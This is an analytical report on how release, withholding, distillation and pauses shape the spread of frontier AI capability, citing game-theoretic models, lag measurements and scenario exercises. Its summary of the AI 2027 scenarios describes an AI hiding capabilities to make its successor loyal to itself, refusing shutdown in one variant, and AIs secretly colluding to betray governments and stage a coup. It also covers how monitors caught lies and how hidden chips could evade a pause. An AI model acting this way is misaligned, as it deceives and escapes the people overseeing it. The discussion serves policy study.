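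When the adversary attacks, it gains what the defender loses, and that amount depends on how many users are still unprotected. Landolt and colleagues solve this contest by working backwards from the last round. The developer's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for each week that it withholds the model from the adversary.

No one has measured the success rates directly, so Landolt and colleagues estimated them by giving benchmark results to five experts simulated by GPT-5.1, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. The model's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the later Claude Mythos Preview can be used to calculate roughly how long each side needs. The calculation in the table covers a single flaw and excludes attacks that copy a patch.

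| Developer's decision | Model each side has | Average weeks to an exploit | Average weeks to a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Withhold from both | Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Defender first | Defender has Mythos Preview, adversary has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 10.2 |

The defender finishes first only in the last row. Public release speeds up both sides but helps the adversary more, because the defender has more steps to complete and still has to wait for users to install the patch. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. In their full calculation, giving both sides successively better models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves the defender's welfare almost unchanged.

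They attribute this to the adversary having a shorter path, but by their estimates the adversary has not always been faster. With GPT-4o, the same calculation gives about 39 weeks for an exploit and 35 for a patch, and the adversary is faster only from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. The case for giving defenders early access therefore depends partly on recent models having improved more at attack than at defence, a trend that future models could reverse.

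### When the developer waits

For Mythos Preview and two flaws, the developer's best choice is to give the defender 24 weeks of exclusive access. Compared with immediate public release, this reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and raises the defender's welfare by 3.48, where 1 is the damage from attacking completely unprotected software for one week. The developer loses 0.05 for each week of delay, or 1.2 in total, which leaves a net gain of 2.28. If the loss were 0.15 a week, the total would be 3.6 and immediate release would be better than waiting 24 weeks, although a shorter delay might still be worthwhile.

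Immediate public release is therefore the best choice when the developer loses a lot by waiting or the new model gives defenders little advantage. A larger jump in capability justifies a longer wait. Withholding the model from both sides rarely makes sense in this game, because the developer loses as much as it would by giving the defender exclusive access for all 48 weeks, and the defender gains nothing.

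To test the result, Landolt and colleagues randomly varied the estimated success rates 150 times for each of four successive pairs of models. Early access for the defender was the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of the draws. However, the variation came from disagreements among the five simulated experts, which all ran on the same language model and could share its mistakes, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

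The recommendation to let defenders go first is much more certain than the recommended length of their head start. That length is about 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 with two, but Landolt and colleagues describe the conversion into calendar time as approximate, and they had no public data on what delay costs a developer. Real cases can also be far from such a small game. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before public release. This suggests that defenders can use a head start, but it doesn't show how many attacks the head start prevented.

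Landolt and colleagues assume that the adversary stays a full generation behind until the developer releases the model. A thief or another company could end that advantage early. If a competitor one month behind, as in the three-company scenario, released its model to everyone, the adversary would have an equally good one after about four weeks, but the average patch in the calculation above takes ten weeks to ship. Developers in a close race might therefore need to agree on a common period of early access. Landolt and colleagues suggest future work on competition between developers, differences among defenders, and safeguards that limit what a model will do. Without such safeguards, the game cannot represent GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI sold to the public with restrictions on hacking.

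They also assume that waiting only hurts the developer, which leaves out OpenBrain's main reason for keeping its models private. If exclusive use of a model for research were worth 0.15 a week to the developer, and lost sales still cost 0.05, each week of delay would bring a net gain of 0.10. The developer would then keep the model from the public for all 48 weeks, even if the delay prevented no attacks. It would still gain by sharing the model with defenders, unless some of them worked for its competitors.

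## How public access spreads capability

A rival or attacker can reach a new model's capability in several ways. Two of them are theft and a competitor's release, either of which could cut short the defenders' head start in Landolt and colleagues' game. Withholding a model blocks only some of these routes, so a simulation has to specify which ones a rival or attacker can use and how long each takes.

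### Channels of diffusion

Capability spreads most easily through ordinary use, such as having the model write code or design experiments. A developer can prevent rivals from using the model this way by withholding it, or by releasing it only to approved customers who don't share their access.

In distillation, a rival collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. The rival's model gains some of the stronger model's skills, and the rival can keep running it after losing access to the stronger one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a developer can make distillation much harder by keeping its best model to itself or to selected customers. Rivals can still learn from the developer's older products and from other companies' models.

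Open weights are one way capability spreads. A developer can keep its own weights private and still sell access to its model, but it can't stop another company from publishing a comparable model that anyone can use instead.

Withholding a model from customers doesn't protect it from theft, as China's theft of a superhuman coder in the AI Futures exercise illustrates. A developer without customers might keep the weights in fewer data centres, which could make them easier to guard, but it would still have to secure them.

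Methods also leak when researchers change employers, talk to friends or work out what a competitor has done from what it publishes. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, several companies built their own within months. Both releases showed competitors that the problem was solvable and worth spending money on. Secrecy can delay that discovery, but it can't stop employees from leaving with what they know. This also complicates any agreement to limit research.

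Finally, a rival can match a frontier system's capability through its own research. Withholding the system can't prevent this, although it deprives the rival of a useful research tool. Epoch AI doubts that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute will find new methods faster than the leaders, because testing ideas takes a lot of hardware.

Few simulations include all these channels. Intelligence Rising includes theft and independent discovery, but neither appears to depend on whether a team has launched a product, so the game leaves out what rivals can learn by buying the product.

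### How much delay withholding buys

A simple formula combines the channels. Suppose a developer finishes a model in month 0 and withholds it from the public for *w* months. A follower needs *d* months to copy it from public access, and would build an equivalent alone by month *T*. The follower then arrives at

min(*w* + *d*, *T*)

which means whichever of the two dates comes first.

For example, if *d* is 4 and *T* is 7, the follower has an equivalent in month 4 if the developer releases the model immediately. If the developer withholds it for six months, copying would take until month 10, but the follower's own research succeeds in month 7, so the follower is delayed by only three months. Each of the first three months of withholding delays the follower by a month, and further withholding has no effect because the follower no longer needs the product.

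Theft adds a third date to the formula. If stolen weights are usable in month 2, the follower arrives in month 2 no matter how long the developer withholds the model. The table shows when the follower arrives for different withholding periods, using the same illustrative numbers and assuming that a follower can use open weights as soon as they are released.

| Months withheld | Follower copies from paid access | Follower downloads open weights | Follower has stolen the weights |
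|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Month 4 | Month 0 | Month 2 |
| 3 | Month 7 | Month 3 | Month 2 |
| 6 | Month 7 | Month 6 | Month 2 |
| 12 | Month 7 | Month 7 | Month 2 |

Withholding a system for six months causes twice as much delay if the developer would otherwise have published the weights as it does if the developer would have sold access. Any claim about whether withholding works is therefore incomplete without a description of what the developer would have done instead.

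The formula treats *T* as fixed, although access to a public model can speed up a rival's research. Suppose the follower would need nine months without that access. Withholding the model for six months would then move the follower's arrival from month 4 to month 9, a delay of five months instead of three. The formula also covers only when the follower matches this one model, and by then the developer may have built a much better one.

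### Measured lags

Epoch AI has measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best models of any kind on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the strongest open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if an open model had to outscore the closed one to count as having caught up. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average gap of three months.

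*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. The institute also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In this test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it.

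AISI used these results to arrive at its estimate of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than this range implies. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking even when new. AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because there were fewer of them.

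Other measurements put the followers further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities in October 2026. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

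None of these figures can go straight into the formula as *d* or *T*. A model that catches up after four months may have done so through distillation, its developer's own research, or both. The gap can also be measured in two directions, as the pseudonymous writer scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The usual measurement is how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now, but the formula needs the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. If the leader is eight points ahead and gains two points a month, the usual measurement gives a gap of four months, but a follower that gains one point a month will take eight months to reach the leader's present level.

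The lag between public models can also understate how long a follower took to catch up, because the leader may have withheld its model before releasing it. In the earlier illustration, if the developer releases immediately, the follower catches up in month 4 and an outside observer measures a lag of four months. If the developer waits six months, the follower catches up in month 7, seven months after the model was finished, but the observer measures a lag of only one month. A shrinking lag could therefore mean that followers have become faster or that leaders are withholding models for longer.

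Epoch AI acknowledges that its figure may understate how far open models trail, because leading companies don't always release their most capable models. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers concentrate on the public ones. A facilitator who starts a game with open models four months behind should add the time the leader has been using its best model in-house.

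### Evidence on distillation

Many AI companies distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Whether a rival can use distillation to catch up depends on how much of the large model's ability the smaller model keeps. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, with smaller models trained on its answers. On a set of mathematics problems, R1 scored 97 per cent, the largest distilled model 94 per cent and the smallest 84 per cent. On graduate-level science questions, they scored 72, 62 and 34 per cent. The small models lost far more scientific knowledge than mathematical skill, so a distilled model can score close to the original on one test and far below it on another.

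Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a company needs severalfold, but probably can't make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. Companies would still need large-scale training by trial and error to develop reasoning across many kinds of task.

American companies and officials say that Chinese competitors distil American models on a huge scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies, described distillation as the core of their strategy and claimed that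 it made their development times "significantly shorter".

China called the accusations unfounded and described distillation as common industry practice, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. By then, Anthropic said it had detected distillation campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories against its generally available models. This fits the idea that distillation depends on public access, although Anthropic can only report the campaigns it notices.

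Evidence from China suggests that the practice is widespread but limited in what it achieves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and The Straits Times published the results in November 2026 in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Companies had moved from academic experiments to industrial use, with software to automate the process and specialist staff to prepare the training material. They could reproduce selected skills in smaller, cheaper systems, but not a leading model's full capabilities.

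Developers can also obstruct distillation without withholding anything. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports Anthropic's early estimate that new safeguards had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent. It is unclear whether that is enough. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process, were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A 90 per cent cut would leave 10 billion, still above that 4 billion, but a 99 per cent cut would leave 1 billion. These figures are rough, and distilling a broader set of skills would presumably take more data.

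Because of the same safeguards, DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly turned to OpenAI, whose defences were looser, and trained their latest models on answers from GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK stresses that this account relies largely on anonymous sources and that nobody has published technical records to support it. If it is true, defending or withholding one company's model does little against distillation while a competitor sells a similar one. In a simulation, *d* would then depend on the least protected of the leading public models.

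### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is a pair of written scenarios in which distillation is one of the main causes of the outcome. In the first, the American government has tightened its controls on chip exports, disrupted distillation and promoted American AI abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. If an American company releases a breakthrough model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030.

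In the second scenario, the government has failed to act. Chinese companies smuggle chips, rent computing power overseas, distil American models and use them for their own AI research. Their models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheap systems abroad. Anthropic argues that a race this close would push companies to release models sooner and with less safety testing, much as NeuroMorph and its competitors do in the three-company scenario.

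Anthropic sells the models that it accuses Chinese companies of copying, and it would benefit from the restrictions it requests, including a law stating that such distillation is illegal. It also chose the policies and outcomes in both scenarios, so it can use the contrast between them to argue for those policies but not to test them.

The delay formula helps separate the effects of the policies that Anthropic combines. If Chinese companies could match an American model on their own in seven months, ending distillation would give the United States a lead of only seven months. A lead of 12 to 24 months requires a later *T*, so most of the gain would have to come from limiting China's hardware. A lead that long would also be unusual, since the largest gap Epoch AI has recorded since 2023 is 14 months.

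In the first scenario, American companies sell their AI worldwide. Distillers could get answers through any new customer abroad, so the lead depends on keeping Chinese developers out without withholding models from anyone else. Anthropic's reported success against distillers suggests this is partly possible, while the distillers' reported move to OpenAI suggests competitors would have to cooperate.

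### Who Does Withholding Delay?

The formula includes only one follower, but withholding a model also delays people who would have used it for protection. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if they can't get the model. Opportunistic adversaries have few resources and become a threat mainly when access is easy. Defenders are the many separate organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software.

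A laboratory has already built a model that is useful for both attack and defence. The laboratory can choose controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by an open-weight release, open weights with safeguards, or open weights with minimal restrictions. "Withholding" here means keeping the weights private, so a hosted service counts as controlled access.

Commey measures the result of each policy by its welfare:

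*W* = ∫ e^(−*ρt*) [*b*(*t*) − *H*(*t*)] d*t* − *I*

Here *b* is the benefit to society at time *t*, *H* is the harm, and the factor with *ρ* discounts the distant future. *I* is a one-time penalty for irreversible losses, such as those caused by model weights that the laboratory can't recall. Harm includes opportunistic misuse and a second part that rises disproportionately as the gap widens between what sophisticated adversaries can do and what defenders can do. Defenders narrow this gap more when more of them take part, because they know different software and work in different places.

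Under controlled access, adversaries and defenders find substitutes at random times, each at a constant rate. If several channels are open, their rates add up, so the average wait is shorter than for any single channel. In a hypothetical case, distillation takes a follower 8 months on average, independent research takes 12 and theft takes 24, or rates of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 a year. The total rate is 3 a year, so the average wait is 4 months. Closing the distillation channel lowers the total to 1.5 a year and doubles the average wait to 8 months.

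Commey's central assumption, "asymmetric proliferation", is that sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. In the main example, adversaries take about 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. After one year of controlled access, an adversary has a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute, compared with 50 per cent for a defender. Immediate release would give both certain access, a gain of 39 percentage points for the adversary and 50 for the defender. If the model is equally useful to both, release adds more to defence, and restriction had been favouring the adversary.

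This result doesn't make release the better policy. Release raises opportunistic adversaries' chance of access from near zero to 100 per cent, because they have almost no other source. It also adds more to attack than to defence if defenders find substitutes faster, or if the model is useful enough to attackers. In one of Commey's counterexamples, adversaries find a substitute four times as quickly as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them, and after a year release has still given them slightly more than it has given defenders. Irreversible losses and safeguards that obstruct legitimate work can also outweigh the benefit to defenders, although removable safeguards are worthwhile if they deter enough casual misuse.

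In a simplified version of the model, the case for release grows as adversaries find substitutes faster, and there is at most one speed above which release is better than control. There is no such speed if opportunistic misuse is severe enough, because control is then better even when sophisticated adversaries get a substitute immediately. If a state already has an equivalent model, restriction can't take it away, and the laboratory has to weigh the misuse and permanent losses that restriction would still prevent against the help it would deny to defenders.

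Early access for defenders works only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. With the main example's numbers, a one-year head start has about a 70 per cent chance of success. If defenders need an average of two years to put protection in place and adversaries need an average of three months to find a substitute, the chance falls to 11 per cent, and even an unlimited head start would barely improve it.

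Commey also compared the four policies across 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs.

| Policy | Welfare in the main example | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders first, then open weights | −1.07 | 31% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.11 | 44% |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 7% |

Commey chose the input ranges rather than estimating them from data, so the shares are not probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access is best in 32 per cent of combinations, almost the same as safeguarded open weights at 33 per cent. The share for controlled access depends more on the amount of opportunistic misuse than on how quickly adversaries find substitutes. It rises from 2.5 per cent in the lowest quarter of the misuse range to 38 per cent in the highest. It falls only from 25 per cent in the quarter where adversaries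 find substitutes most slowly to 13 per cent in the quarter where they find them fastest.

Two features of the model limit how far it applies to a developer's choice. It assumes that defenders under controlled access have to find a substitute, as adversaries do. That fits a system kept in-house or limited to a few customers, but a hospital could subscribe to one on public sale. The model also treats the two groups' search times as independent, which Commey acknowledges rules out shocks that affect both. A competitor's open-weight release is such a shock, because attackers and defenders can download it on the same day. The assumed asymmetry between the groups is more plausible when adversaries rely on theft or fraudulent accounts, which law-abiding defenders can't use.

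### What defenders and ordinary users gain

A recent incident shows why defenders might want their own copy of a model's weights. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Commey recounts that its staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions. Commercial models refused the task because the material contained real attack commands, so the staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. OpenAI's investigation found that the main source of the attack was an internal research model that no customer could use, so withholding the model from the public had not stopped it from harming an outsider. Commey cautions that the incident doesn't show that publishing weights would have prevented the attack.

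Ordinary users also benefit from open models. AISI notes that they can host a model privately, adapt it to particular tasks and keep a stable version that the developer can't alter or withdraw. Open models can also be much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers get the same low prices, and AISI found that safeguards on the open models barely hindered its tests.

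Attackers may also make use of access faster than defenders. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, considers this overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics within a week as a ransomware gang can.

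Not everyone who can download a model can run it. Commey notes that the developer of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. A state or a large criminal group may have such hardware on release day, while a small hospital may have to wait for a hosted service or a smaller version. A facilitator who gives everyone an open model at the same time would overstate how soon the hospital could defend itself.

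## How a pause is represented and what it changes

Competitors trail the frontier partly because the leading developers keep improving their models. If the leaders stop, a competitor four months behind can catch up, and a model already on sale may remain the best in the world for years. A pause therefore changes the effects of both release and secrecy. How much it changes them depends on what stops, since "pause" can mean anything from one company suspending a training run for two weeks to governments switching off most of the world's AI chips.

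### What a modeller has to specify

Training a stronger model, running research experiments, making chips, using a finished model inside the company and selling it are separate activities, and a pause can stop some of them while others continue. Suppose Alder and Birch, the two developers from the earlier examples, agree only to stop training new models. Alder's staff can still use the existing model to write code and design experiments, so the company may come out of the pause with much better methods and immediately train a far stronger model. If the agreement bans only sales, development may speed up, because the chips that served customers can be used for research.

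The modeller also has to decide whom the pause binds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. Both estimates are for reaching today's frontier, and nobody knows how much longer superintelligence would take.

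How a pause is verified can determine whether the public keeps its AI. In *AI 2027*, diplomats consider having inspectors confirm that AI chips are off, which is the easiest pause to verify but also ends every service that runs on those chips. Devices built into the chips could instead report what each chip is doing, so companies could keep serving customers under supervision. Scher and colleagues describe the cruder method of connecting chips with slow cables. With 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections than serving a finished model does, so the chips could still run existing models for customers but couldn't train a large successor.

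Finally, a simulation has to specify how a pause ends. If it ends on a fixed date, players can prepare to race as soon as it expires. If it ends when AI is safe, someone has to judge whether that has happened, and a company that expects to win will want a lenient judge. A pause can also end because a player cheats, and the rules for cheating need their own numerical values.

### Hidden chips and better algorithms

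AI 2027 includes a simple rule for cheating, in which a secret cluster with 5 per cent of the former compute does research about 5 per cent as fast. During a five-year pause, such a project would make three months of ordinary progress. If it already had a model like Agent-4, which makes OpenBrain's research at least 50 times faster, the same rule would give it at least two and a half years of ordinary progress every year. Hidden chips could therefore defeat a pause that began after AI had automated research, though they would be a minor problem in one that began earlier.

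Scher and colleagues give figures that a facilitator could use to set the size of the hidden project. They measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations a chip performs, and would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. This limit is slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach it. At the same rate per chip, about 130 chips could reach it in three months.

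They expect intelligence agencies to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be very hard to find. A determined cheat could therefore probably complete a training run at the limit. A run a thousand times larger, at 10²⁷ FLOP, would need about 130,000 chips for three months, and a data centre that size is hard to hide because of its buildings and power use.

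Better algorithms would gradually undo this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after a six-year pause, the run that once needed 130,000 chips would need about 180, which inspectors might well miss. Sudden advances could undo the protection sooner. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven.

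This is the main reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. They argue that the alternative is to monitor ever smaller computers, eventually including personal ones. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research, and they would monitor these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. However, the threefold annual fall is a historical average from a large industry working in the open. A game that assumed the same pace among a few scientists in hiding would probably exaggerate the danger.

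### A pause that America wanted and one that China wanted

Kwa's two AI Futures games show how much can depend on which government asks for a pause. In the earlier game, which resembled a scenario called "Plan A", the American government was more worried about AI and more competent than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and Kwa reports that the humans won easily because the pause succeeded. In "Optimal China", the game with two levels of public access, China was the worried and competent government, but it failed to get a pause and the AIs won easily.

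He attributes the difference to what each side could expect without a deal. In the Plan A game, the United States could have won the race without one, at some risk of an AI takeover. China faced losing everything, so it was happy with almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to support it against the United States. In Optimal China, even if the Chinese government put all its resources into catching up on compute and was ahead on safety, it could still have nothing to offer an American government that was winning and didn't care about takeover.

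Suppose each government values complete control of a safe future at 100 points and an AI takeover at zero, and that without a deal to pause, the United States will either win everything or lose control of its AI. If American leaders put the risk of takeover at 40 per cent, racing is worth 60 points to them. They gain from any safe pause that gives them more than 60, which leaves less than 40 for China. If they put the risk at 2 per cent, they will insist on at least 98.

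China's own fear of a takeover gives it no leverage in this model, because it expects nothing from the race in either case. It could gain leverage by convincing American leaders that the risk of a takeover was higher, or by making an American victory less certain. If China could credibly threaten to halve the American chance of winning, racing would be worth 49 points to leaders who saw a 2 per cent risk of takeover. That would leave 51 points to negotiate over, although the threat might start a war that left less for everyone.

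Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, and one participant wanted to try the scenario again with a China that pushed harder for a deal early. China had little time to negotiate, because the game began about nine months before superintelligence and each turn covered one to three months, which gave it three to nine turns. A game that started two years earlier would give China more time to build data centres and win over other countries. The result is therefore partly a finding about late negotiations, and it can't establish that China lacks the means to obtain a pause.

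The two games also cannot isolate the effect of pausing. They differed in which government was cautious and how competent it was, and the AI's goals were drawn at random. A competent American government might have supervised its companies more closely and survived without a treaty, while a pause led by careless officials might have failed. To test the pause itself, organisers would need to keep the governments and the AI's goals the same, vary only whether the agreement took effect, and run enough games to average out differences between players. Kwa's explanation of the outcomes is plausible, but it rests on one game of each kind.

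### Public AI when the frontier stands still

The participant who thought that public AIs could have mattered in a pause did not say why. A likely reason is that a released model goes out of date quickly during a race but stays at the frontier during a pause.

Suppose a company releases its best model while using AI that makes its research ten times faster. Three months later, the company has made 30 months of ordinary progress and the public's model is well behind. If training and research had stopped everywhere on the day of release, the public would still have a model as good as the company's. Outside researchers would have time to find its faults, and those faults would still matter because officials would be relying on the same model. Maintainers of ordinary software could use it to repair flaws before attackers got anything better. This work takes months, and the public didn't have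 that time in a game that ended in superintelligence after about nine months.

A pause also preserves any existing gap between a company's internal models and the public's. If OpenBrain had stopped all development in September 2027, it would have had Agent-4 in-house while the public had Agent-3-mini, possibly for years. Public AI would matter much more if the agreement also required the company to release its best model or stop using it. A pause would also give small actors more time to use their tenth of the world's hardware, but it wouldn't give them more hardware.

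Attackers would also have more time, and publication can make the pause harder to maintain. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that as powerful AI spreads, more groups become able to do frontier research, so more of them have to agree to stop. The worst case would be a model with public weights that can do AI research, since anyone with hidden chips could run it secretly. Selling access through a supervised service would keep the public near the frontier without giving a private copy to anyone who might break the pause.

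### The slowdown in AI 2027

AI 2027 has a "slowdown" ending, but it doesn't include a general pause. It begins in October 2027, after a leak has revealed that Agent-4 may be working against OpenBrain. The committee of executives and officials that now supervises the company votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first, but locks the shared memory through which its half a million copies exchanged thoughts, so they have to write to each other in English. Weaker models check these messages for lies, and researchers use the lies they find to train a lie detector.

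OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise. They isolate versions of Agent-4 saved in different weeks and question each about its earlier work. The versions can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict one another. The researchers discover that Agent-4 has largely learned how to read the internal workings of AI models and has been hiding this so that it could make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to older models such as Agent-3.

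OpenBrain's next model, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can follow. It still has the wrong goals, but it can't plan anything substantial without being noticed. Safer-1 makes AI research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4 by this point. OpenBrain has given up most of its speed but still makes more than a year and a half of ordinary progress each month.

In November the president protects OpenBrain's lead by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. As part of the "slowdown", he effectively shuts down the AI projects of five trailing American companies for good and has most of their hardware sold to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 per cent. American companies together have about 70 per cent, but according to *AI 2027* the rest is in small clusters, used for critical work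 or too hard to bring up to the required security.

By December the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, has caught up. China fears that OpenBrain's fivefold advantage in compute will soon make the American lead permanent, and considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. Diplomats discuss a complete pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. Their engineers believe they could verify an agreement, but neither government wants to appear weak or trusts the other to comply. The negotiations fail, much as they do in Optimal China.

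OpenBrain uses Safer-1 to develop Safer-2, which has the goals its designers intended and helps build Safer-3. By February 2028, Safer-3 is making research 200 times faster, nearly three times the speed-up from Agent-4. The whole slowdown has lasted about four months. Safer-3 lists a deal with China among the president's options, but he chooses to race. When OpenBrain reaches superintelligence with Safer-4 in April, some researchers beg for more time to check it but don't get it.

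The public gains little from the slowdown while it lasts. After Agent-3-mini in July 2027, the next public release in the story is a smaller version of Safer-4 in May 2028, which is instructed to improve people's opinion of AI. During the presidential election, the committee does give both major parties equal access to Safer-3 for campaign advice, partly on principle and partly because members fear that someone would expose any favouritism. A player controlling a withheld model could face the same pressure in any election year.

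The two countries reach a treaty in July 2028, negotiated by their AIs. DeepCent's model secretly admits to Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China and will betray the country in return for resources in space. The two models design a new AI to enforce their bargain, along with chips that can run only AIs that comply with the treaty. Both governments gradually replace their hardware, and in 2030 the Chinese government falls in a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years.

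The other ending, in which OpenBrain keeps racing, also has a public release of superhuman AI in 2028 and a treaty that creates a shared AI. But in this ending the American system has the wrong goals too, and the shared AI kills almost everyone in 2030. The endings differ because, in the one where humans survive, OpenBrain uses the months of slower progress to replace a hostile AI with one that has the intended goals.

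*AI 2027* says its slowdown ending was harder to write because the aim was to reach a good outcome from a difficult start. It also describes the ending's assumptions about AI safety as optimistic and doesn't recommend the ending as a plan. One important assumption is that Agent-4 lets OpenBrain shut it down, which Agent-4 doesn't do in the AI Futures Project's three-company scenario.

### MIRI's four scenarios

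Barnett and Scher propose a much longer stop and compare it with three alternatives. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work, then use them to impose a global halt that might last decades. In "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence and control everyone else's development. "Light-Touch" leaves private companies mostly free, much as they are today. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold back because they expect their rivals to attack any project that gets too far ahead.

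| Scenario | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher strongly favour the halt before they begin the comparison, and the ratings are their own judgments. The low rating for war assumes that countries have agreed to stop and continue to comply. If one of them started a secret project and the others bombed it, the halt could end in the conflict that makes Threat of Sabotage look so dangerous. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that the halt would be hard to achieve, would delay the benefits of AI and would be an incomplete strategy, since people would still have to decide how to resume.

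Threat of Sabotage can produce something close to a pause without any agreement. Each country must be able to see its rivals' progress and disrupt it before they gain a decisive advantage. Each country's security therefore has to be strong enough to keep terrorists from getting its models but weak enough to let other governments in. A developer that hid its best model perfectly would make the arrangement less stable, because rivals might misjudge what it had and attack.

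### An agreement that keeps existing AI running

Barnett and Scher's halt stops both the development and the deployment of frontier AI. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted six months later, in November 2025, aims to stop the advance towards superintelligence while letting people keep using existing AI services, such as current versions of ChatGPT.

| Size of training run | Treatment under the agreement |
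|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors approve and monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from supervised exceptions |

A company also couldn't evade the ban by retraining an old model, because further training of models that predate the agreement would be limited to 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many have public weights, so governments can't stop people from using them but could prevent large modifications. The ban might exempt medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

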